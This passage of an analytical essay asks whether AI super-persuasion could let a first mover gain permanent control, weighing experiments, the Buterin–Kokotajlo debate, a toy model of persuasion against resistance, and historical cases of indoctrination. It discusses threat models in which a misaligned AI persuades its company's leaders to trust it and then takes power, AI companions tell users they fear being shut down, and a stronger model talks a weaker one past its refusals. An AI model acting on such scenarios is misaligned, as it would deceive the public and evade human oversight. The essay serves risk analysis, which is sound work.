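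Research gives some support to this worry. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) concludes that AI-assisted discussion can push people's opinions apart by affirming and reinforcing what they already think. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued for their own opinion against an AI that argued back. Compared with writing an essay alone, this reduced the polarisation of their opinions by 0.43 standard deviations and of their feelings about the other side by 0.33. The effect probably depends on whether the AI agrees with people or argues with them. Outside experiments, where people can choose their own AI, most will presumably choose one that agrees with them.

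A rival can also attack a persuader's reputation instead of its arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message saying that the AI was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive than a neutral message did. Politicians would accuse a hostile chatbot of bias anyway, so this defence is fast and takes almost no extra effort. But it is weak, since a 28% cut would reduce a shift of 13 points to about 9. The accusation also doesn't need to be true, so it could work equally well against an honest chatbot.

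If each party came to trust only its own AI, one persuader would find it very hard to convert everybody. Such entrenched division is a danger, but it does little to support the argument about a single first mover, which depends on the parties changing their minds.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives a better reason to doubt that rivals cancel each other out. In its model, a ruling elite can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to change public opinion, with large changes costing disproportionately more, but it doesn't know which policy it will want next. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the change. If 90% of people support a policy and the elite later wants the opposite, it must move opinion by 40 points. If only 52% support it, the elite must move opinion by 2 points, which costs 1/400 as much. An elite without rivals therefore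 never gains by making opinion more united, and cheaper persuasion moves society towards an even split sooner.

When two opposed elites alternate in power, an evenly split public is also cheap for the next government to win over. Each elite therefore has a reason to push opinion so far that its rival can't afford to reverse it. If the rival would pay to move opinion by at most 30 points, support above 80% is safe. Kunievsky calls such ranges of opinion "semi-lock" regions. Competition between the elites can make society more or less polarised, depending on the costs of persuasion and on where opinion starts.

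People in this model never learn to resist, so we can't use it to judge whether such a plan would succeed. It does suggest that whoever has power first could use even a short turn to make things harder for a rival with equally good tools.

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* questions whether the truth would win a contest between equal persuaders, as some people hope. It argues that people have a poor record of changing their minds about something that trusted and intelligent people around them believe. Having two AIs argue against each other would help only if listeners could tell from the debate which one was right, and the AIs might not be able to catch each other's lies.

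### Defences made from the same technology

The most developed version of the claim about defences comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects to a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published that April, in which misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. He argues that in the scenario, the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same.

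He recommends countering super-persuasion with a wider variety of information sources and an AI on each person's own device that is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less superintelligent analyser. The Taiwanese app Message Checker, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early step in this direction.

Buterin admits that getting everyone to adopt such defences quickly would be very difficult. He thinks it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. This priority is sensible because those people would also be the best targets for a persuader that couldn't convert the whole public.

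Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would build the analysers. In his scenario, nobody works out how to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leading company wrongly believes it has succeeded. By the time another company could build a trustworthy analyser, the leading AI might already be working to undermine it. He thinks even a six-month lead is probably too long for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

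The leading companies have recently been less than three months apart, so that part of Kokotajlo's condition seems to hold for now. But in the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski warned that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If so, the defenders' AIs might share the attacker's faults. Tom Davidson was less worried about a six-month delay, because a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. His reason is much less reassuring about persuasion, which doesn't need new factories.

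Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. He has a good point about adoption, because a defence can exist for years without reaching the people who need it. By 2024, researchers had a chatbot that could talk people out of conspiracy theories, which is at least a related skill, but nobody had arranged for people with chatbot-induced delusions to talk to something like it.

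An AI defender may also be open to persuasion. The company Maritaca AI had language models hold long conversations with one another, and reports that the stronger model got the weaker one to write essays against the scientific consensus that it would have refused to write if asked directly. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether AI agents kept a new position on a controversial claim through eight unrelated exchanges. Persuasion made lasting changes more common in the GPT and Mistral models, especially when it used evidence or endorsements from authorities. The Llama model often made lasting changes even when nobody had tried to persuade it.

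LeCun imagined the hostile AI talking to its target's assistant, but these results suggest that the assistant shouldn't reply. It would be safer for it to judge each message separately, because a stronger system could gradually persuade it over a conversation. Even then, an attacker who could download the same assistant could test millions of messages on a private copy and send only the ones that got through. Open-weight assistants protect people from a dishonest owner, but they make this kind of testing easier.

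### A simple model of the race

A small calculation can show how the speed of persuasion, the speed of resistance and the length of secrecy interact. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these numbers for a whole society.

Suppose that everyone starts out unpersuaded, and that a fraction *a* of the unpersuaded convert each week. In week *T*, people discover the campaign. From then on, the unpersuaded also become permanently resistant at a rate *g* per week. By week *T*, the share still unpersuaded has fallen to e^(−*aT*). Each of these people will eventually either convert or become resistant, and the chance that they convert first is *a*/(*a* + *g*). The total share ever converted is therefore

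1 − e^(−*aT*) + e^(−*aT*) · *a*/(*a* + *g*).

Let *g* be 0.10, so that resistance would reach half of the unpersuaded in about seven weeks if the persuader stopped. The results for three strengths of persuader are:

| Rate of conversion per week (*a*) | Discovered at once | Discovered after 10 weeks | Discovered after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5% | 9% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 32% | 71% |
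| 0.05 | 33% | 60% | 95% |

Even the persuader in the middle row is extraordinary, since it would convert half of a population in about 35 weeks if nobody resisted. If people began resisting when they discovered it, the persuader would need to stay hidden for about 26 weeks to convert half.

A weak campaign can compensate by staying hidden longer. With *a* at 0.005 and two years of secrecy, it converts 43% of people, not far behind a campaign four times as strong that stays hidden for six months. This matters for slightly slanted chatbots, which would probably be harder to detect than aggressive ones.

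If people discover the campaign at once, only the ratio of *a* to *g* matters. If AI makes both persuasion and resistance ten times faster, the share converted in the middle row stays at 17% with immediate discovery, but rises from 32% to 89% if discovery still takes ten weeks. Even if defences keep pace with persuasion, as LeCun expects, people would also have to notice the danger correspondingly faster to prevent that rise.

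The model has so far assumed that converts stay converted. Suppose instead that 2% of them lapse each week and become unpersuaded again, while resistance remains permanent. After a year of secrecy, the middle campaign has about 44% of the population as converts. That share falls to 23% a year after discovery, about 10% after two years, and less than 1% after five. People who lapse may convert again, but they all eventually become resistant, so the share of converts falls towards zero. The first mover therefore has a year or two when it could have many followers, and it has to achieve lock-in before they lapse.

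The fading depends on resistance being complete. If resistance only halves the rate of conversion, resistant people convert at 1% a week while converts lapse at 2%, and about a third of the population remains converted for as long as the campaign continues. Somebody would then have to stop the campaign, because exposing it would not be enough.

The model also treats everyone as equally persuadable and leaves out rivals, friends and family. It counts people who convert without measuring how deeply, so it is more likely to overestimate the first mover than to underestimate it.

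### If the persuader improves gradually

In the model, the persuader is at full strength from the first day. If it instead starts weak and improves over several years, it converts hardly anyone in the early months, so a long delay in discovering it does little harm. Resistance then spreads while almost everyone is still unpersuaded, and few people are left to convert by the time the persuader is strong. The gradual-spread objection is therefore powerful when its assumptions hold.

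But gradual improvement doesn't help if the resistance people learned from the weak version fails against the strong one. Each large improvement would then return many resistant people to the unpersuaded group. Gradual improvement also doesn't help if the early version is too weak for anyone to notice and people discover the system only once it has become strong.

Buterin also told 80,000 Hours that the pattern of growth affects a leader's advantage. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening. The worst case is a single leap, because whoever makes the first big discovery can immediately use it to make the others.

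Persuasion in short conversations looks safer than any of these, because a tenfold increase in training computation adds only about 1.6 points. If a rival always has a third as much computation as the leader, it stays about 0.8 points behind, however much they both use. A sudden head start would have to come from a new method of persuasion, not more computation.

### Too slow or too fast

Barnes's view of timing creates a problem for the argument whether AI progress is slow or fast. If it is slow, people have years to grow suspicious while rivals catch up and software companies build filters. If it is fast, an AI that can plan, hack and do research may arrive before persuasion has time to change society. Barnes thought the outcome would then depend mostly on whether people had made that AI safe.

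For persuasion to be the main danger, there has to be a window between these two cases. Barnes defined the window as ending when AI can plan across different areas over several months, well enough to do 90% of a chief executive's job. She thought persuasion might come first because a system can learn it from conversations lasting minutes or hours, with skilled humans to imitate. Even so, she guessed that the chance of a window of at least a year was 30% or less for each kind of persuader she imagined. If the window does open, the first mover still needs a lead, secrecy and lock-in before the window closes.

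The record up to 2026 makes the window look narrower. Measured persuasion has improved in small steps, from 10.6 points for the best models in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to about 13 points in their 2026 experiments, although the two sets of experiments covered different issues. At some point AI became more persuasive than elite human debaters, with no visible upheaval in what societies believe.

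Other AI abilities have improved very quickly. In July 2025, Buterin noted that the length of task an AI can complete on its own had been doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute has since estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for a stricter version of that measure. AI may therefore become able to carry out long plans while its persuasiveness in single conversations is still improving by a few points at a time.

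The same record gives less support to the hope that people learn resistance from weaker persuaders. Hundreds of millions of people have now used chatbots for years, but the chatbots' measured persuasive effect hasn't shrunk. The models may have improved just fast enough to hide growing resistance. Researchers could check by repeating an old experiment with the same model and new participants. If a 2024 version of GPT-4o now moved people much less than it did then, people would probably have learned some resistance. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

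The window could still exist for a companion or assistant that persuades people over months, because a breakthrough in that kind of persuasion might not show up in experiments with quarter-hour conversations. But during those months, rivals would be catching up and other AI abilities would be advancing.

Persuasion could also matter even if AI improves fast. A powerful AI might use it early because it takes few resources and is hard to notice. If competitors were only weeks or months behind, the AI wouldn't have time to change a whole society's beliefs, but it might persuade its own company's leaders to trust it and then take power by other means. That would be Bostrom's scenario with persuasion as a first step.

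Barnes raised the other possibility. She suspected that she had paid too much attention to whether persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI. People might learn to make AI that obeys them but still be unable to tell a good moral argument from a merely convincing one. No AI would take over, so progress in other abilities would not make persuasion irrelevant. The danger would come from people using obedient AI to persuade one another, and a company or government with a lead could be the first mover. This avoids the fast half of the dilemma, but the first mover would still have to convert people before its rivals caught up.

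## Whether a temporary success could become permanent

The argument's fifth premise is that people could never undo what a first mover had done to their society. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a terrible society that people could never escape.

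A false belief does not meet this definition just because millions of people hold it. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years and probably killed many of them. But later doctors could still count how many patients survived, and the practice began to die out once some of them did so in the nineteenth century.

Ord points out that people might even want the dystopia they live in, for instance because they share a misguided ideology. A successful persuader could bring this about, and the result would be hard to reverse because people who sincerely prefer their new values have no reason to restore the old ones.

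Permanence is very hard to achieve, though. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of falling in any year, which would make it unusually stable. It has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To last indefinitely, it has to keep reducing the risk. If it halved the annual risk every ten years, its chance of never falling would be about 82%. So a first mover that was quite vulnerable at the start could still last indefinitely if it had some way to become steadily harder to remove.

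Human rulers have never made their success permanent, partly because they die and their successors want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could change that, because a machine can store a set of values exactly and many copies can check one another for errors. They think institutions run by such machines could pursue the same goals for millions of years. But this would require far more than skill at persuasion.

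### Renewing the effect

An assistant that people consulted every day could easily renew its persuasive effect before it wore off, and people might find the assistant hard to give up. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes expected assistants to connect people to other services and keep track of their information. Someone who began to doubt their assistant would have to rearrange much of their life to get rid of it.

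On its own, continued persuasion by the AI system can maintain the new beliefs only while the system keeps running and people keep using it. If a court order or a cyberattack shut it down for a few months, its users would have time to drift back to their earlier beliefs. The first mover would therefore need to prevent anyone from interrupting the system.

### The point of no return

Someone who suspects an assistant of lying can complain to a regulator, a newspaper or an independent testing laboratory. Past Barnes's "point of no return", the persuader would control the judgements of these institutions too. Barnes didn't spell out how, but officials and journalists might come to trust the persuader's assistant, as everyone else does, and ask it how to test AI for truthfulness. The persuader's systems would then pass the tests they adopt, and its competitors' systems would fail. An outsider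 could still run an honest test, but nobody with authority would believe the result.

Some of Barnes's scenarios show how this could begin without anyone planning it. Technology companies, under pressure to stop fake news, might build systems that reply to false posts and keep whichever replies change the most minds. This is much like training an AI to persuade people, with experts choosing the conclusions. If a government then threatened to regulate AI companions, the companions could tell their users that they were afraid of being modified or shut down. People who feared hostile propaganda might also welcome technology that kept their own beliefs from changing.

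In Barnes's optimistic scenario, people adopt truthful assistants before persuasion becomes too powerful, and independent groups certify which systems are truthful. Most people use a browser extension that hides advertisements and anything that doesn't come from a certified human or AI. On disputed questions, the certified systems mostly report what different groups believe. So far, chatbots have spread first, with hundreds of millions of users, while hardly anyone uses such a filter.

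She also warned that even a careful attempt to ensure truthfulness could lock in existing mistakes. In 1950, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. A filter that treated expert consensus as truth would have hidden evidence that continents do move, and if everyone had used it, geologists might have taken much longer to discover their mistake.

A country with a dominant AI assistant could plausibly reach the point of no return. Reaching it worldwide would be harder, because the persuader would have to win over every institution that people could turn to, including foreign ones. Judgements about moral questions would also be easier to corrupt than judgements about whether a bridge will stand up.

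### When belief is no longer needed

A persuader doesn't have to keep its converts if it can use them to gain power that they can't take back. A persuaded majority might vote for emergency powers, or a persuaded board might give one person control of a leading AI company. The new rulers could then replace officials and soldiers with AI systems they control, leaving the public unable to remove those rulers if it changed its mind a year later.

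Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing people matters so much because states have always needed their citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, and they can refuse orders, while machines would obey whoever controlled them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past a large force of East German police and soldiers, who did not shoot. A month later the Berlin Wall was open.

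A temporary success could most plausibly become permanent if the first mover used it to take power and then replaced the police and army with machines, because people would have to hold the false belief only briefly. But no state can yet make that replacement, so a first mover that succeeded today would have to keep its followers for years until the technology was ready. If it waited for the technology before it began persuading, AI might by then be able to seize power without winning over the public.

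### Teaching the next generation

A regime that controls the schools can also bring up children who have never believed anything else. Barnes's pessimistic scenario included AI tutors trained to instil an ideology. Researchers would follow pupils for years to learn which tactics worked, and use the pupils' conversations to predict who would join a protest or the ruling party. But in the scenario she considered most typical, the tutors were only slightly better at indoctrination than existing schools. Their advantage came from giving each pupil more individual attention and from the absence of dissenting teachers.

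Nazi Germany provides some of the best evidence on how long such teaching lasts. From 1933 to 1945, schools and the compulsory Hitler Youth taught children racial hatred, and in schools it ran throughout the curriculum. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

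About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. People who were 15 or younger when the regime fell were still affected more than fifty years later. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling probably did more than radio or cinema. Like the radio broadcasts, schooling had the most effect where anti-Semitism was already common, here in districts where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914.

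So indoctrination can last a lifetime. But the Nazis controlled education almost completely for twelve years, and only about one in ten of the generation they affected most ended up as committed anti-Semites, although some of the others held milder prejudices. The share was much lower among people born after 1950, so the generation brought up under the Nazis mostly failed to pass on its extreme views.

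Many German adults didn't abandon Nazism as soon as it was defeated, either. *Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) reports surveys from the American zone of Germany and parts of Berlin. In November 1945, 53% of adults called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out. The figure fell to 42% the following July, but by August 1947 it was 55%, and 68% among people under 30. Some of those who gave this answer may have been thinking of jobs rather than race. In July 1947, people who tended to excuse Nazism preferred economic security to individual liberty by 70% to 22%.

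Support for Nazi ideas faded in the decades after the war. In polls reproduced by Landschaftsverband Rheinland, a regional authority, the share of people who thought Germany was better off without Jews fell from 37% in 1952 to 18% in 1963. A poll taken after the Suez crisis of 1956, reported in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Every Fourth German Still Wants No Jews in Germany Poll Reveals*, found that 42% of West Germans thought Hitler would have been one of the world's greatest statesmen but for the war. Only 3% said they would support a new Nazi movement. Others may have kept such support to themselves, but many people seem to have admired Hitler without wanting the regime back.

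After forty years of communist rule in East Germany, the former ruling party won only about 16% of the vote in the free election of March 1990, but some attitudes lasted much longer. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that East and West Germans would need one or two generations to reach similar views about the role of government, according to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*.

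Even that may have been optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should provide financial security for groups such as the sick and the old. By 2017, the gap for the sick was still about 10 points, and at its recent pace it would take almost another century to close. Young people born to East German parents after reunification also tended to favour state support. But this is weak evidence about indoctrination, because people can learn to value a welfare state by living in one, and high unemployment in the east gave people there another reason to want one.

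In both countries, the regime lost control of the schools, so the surveys show how long beliefs last after a regime falls. It is hard to know what Germans would believe today if the Nazis had kept power for another three generations.

### Fewer and stickier ideologies

Persuasive AI could make beliefs more permanent even if no single actor was in charge. Kokotajlo expected unequal tools to leave fewer and more powerful ideologies. He thought these would also split less often, because whoever ran the tools could keep the doctrine uniform. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo replied that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number.

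Much of this entrenchment might come from believers themselves. Kokotajlo expected many people to use persuasive AI to strengthen their faith in whatever they already believed, and Barnes imagined a virtual preacher that helps its followers do so. A modest improvement in keeping believers could make a large difference over time. If 70% of each generation keeps its parents' beliefs, only 17% of the original group's descendants still hold them after five generations, not counting anyone who returns to them. If AI raised the 70% to 98%, about 90% would still hold them.

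Barnes thought this would favour ideologies that spread aggressively, and that their truth would matter less. Kulveit and colleagues add that an ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, but it might survive if AI systems could keep spreading it.

But a first mover couldn't use these tools to spread any belief it liked. Beliefs that spread well tend to resemble ones people already find attractive, so a company promoting something bizarre would struggle against rivals promoting something familiar. Several rigid ideologies would also be less dangerous than one in an important respect, because people living under each could see that others lived differently. Having several would become an existential catastrophe only if all of them stayed rigid forever, or if conflict between their followers led to some other disaster.

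### What could undo it

Apart from converts losing interest, the most common threat to a new regime comes from its own members. Mao Zedong's colleagues arrested his widow and her closest allies less than a month after his death in September 1976, and in 1981 the party officially blamed him for the Cultural Revolution. The leaders of a company that had secretly converted a country could easily fall out too. A single AI wouldn't need a successor, so it might avoid this problem.

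Other countries can also intervene. It took foreign armies to remove Hitler. Information from abroad is a less reliable way to weaken a regime. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life under communism, apparently because they enjoyed the entertainment. Even so, a regime limited to one country wouldn't destroy humanity's potential unless it spread, or at least stopped everyone else from building a better future.

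Beliefs can also lead to policies that visibly fail. Americans banned alcohol through a constitutional amendment that took effect in 1920. Repeal required approval by three-quarters of the states, which must have looked almost impossible at first, but it succeeded in 1933. Failure can take longer to have an effect under a dictatorship. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, kept official support until the mid-1960s despite decades of poor results.

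A false belief would last longest if it never caused visible failures. Barnes worried that people might wrongly decide that AI systems are conscious, or wrongly decide that they aren't. Either mistake could affect an enormous number of beings, but farming and other practical work would continue as before. A first mover interested only in changing moral beliefs could run the economy well and give people little reason to reconsider.

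### Making other disasters more likely

Persuasive AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without causing a lock-in. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes other existential risks worse, such as war between great powers. People who can't agree on basic facts, or who trust dishonest advisers, might handle engineered diseases or powerful AI badly.

Kokotajlo mainly defended this weaker claim. He thought that even a small decline in collective judgement would make AI harder to govern and could contribute to revolutions or a third world war. Barnes took both possibilities seriously. She described stable authoritarianism as an extreme outcome and also thought that poor decisions by society could lead people to mishandle other dangerous technologies.

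The weaker claim could matter more than the dramatic one. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of existential catastrophe this century, and that badly damaged public judgement would raise it to 11%. If such damage has an even chance of happening, it adds half a percentage point on average. A lock-in through persuasion would need a probability of 1 in 200 to add as much. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

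On the other hand, Barnes pointed out that people have often warned that public judgement is getting worse and have usually been wrong, and she thought social media probably hadn't increased polarisation. She therefore wanted stronger evidence than usual before treating persuasion as a serious problem.

### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even without a first mover. In their account, economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they depend on people. Workers earn most of the income, for example, and their spending guides what companies produce. As AI becomes better and cheaper at each job, companies and governments have reasons to replace people one decision at a time. Eventually the economy may keep growing while people have little say in it and perhaps can't afford the land and energy they need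 to live.

| | Sudden, hidden persuasion | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains control | One first mover | AI systems, through many separate decisions |
| Persuasion far above human level | Necessary | Not necessary |
| A long head start | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Secrecy or great speed | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Why people can't reverse it | The first mover controls their beliefs or holds power over them | Economies and states no longer need them |

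People would presumably try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues think people's solutions could weaken them further. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people could also use their growing wealth to influence public opinion, which would require only ordinary persuasion by many companies.

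Their argument avoids the most doubtful premises of the argument about sudden persuasion, but its weakness is that it depends on voters and governments failing to act for many years, while they still have power and can see what is happening. They would have much more warning than the victims of a secret campaign, but warning is not always enough. Governments agreed to limit climate change in 1992, and annual carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.
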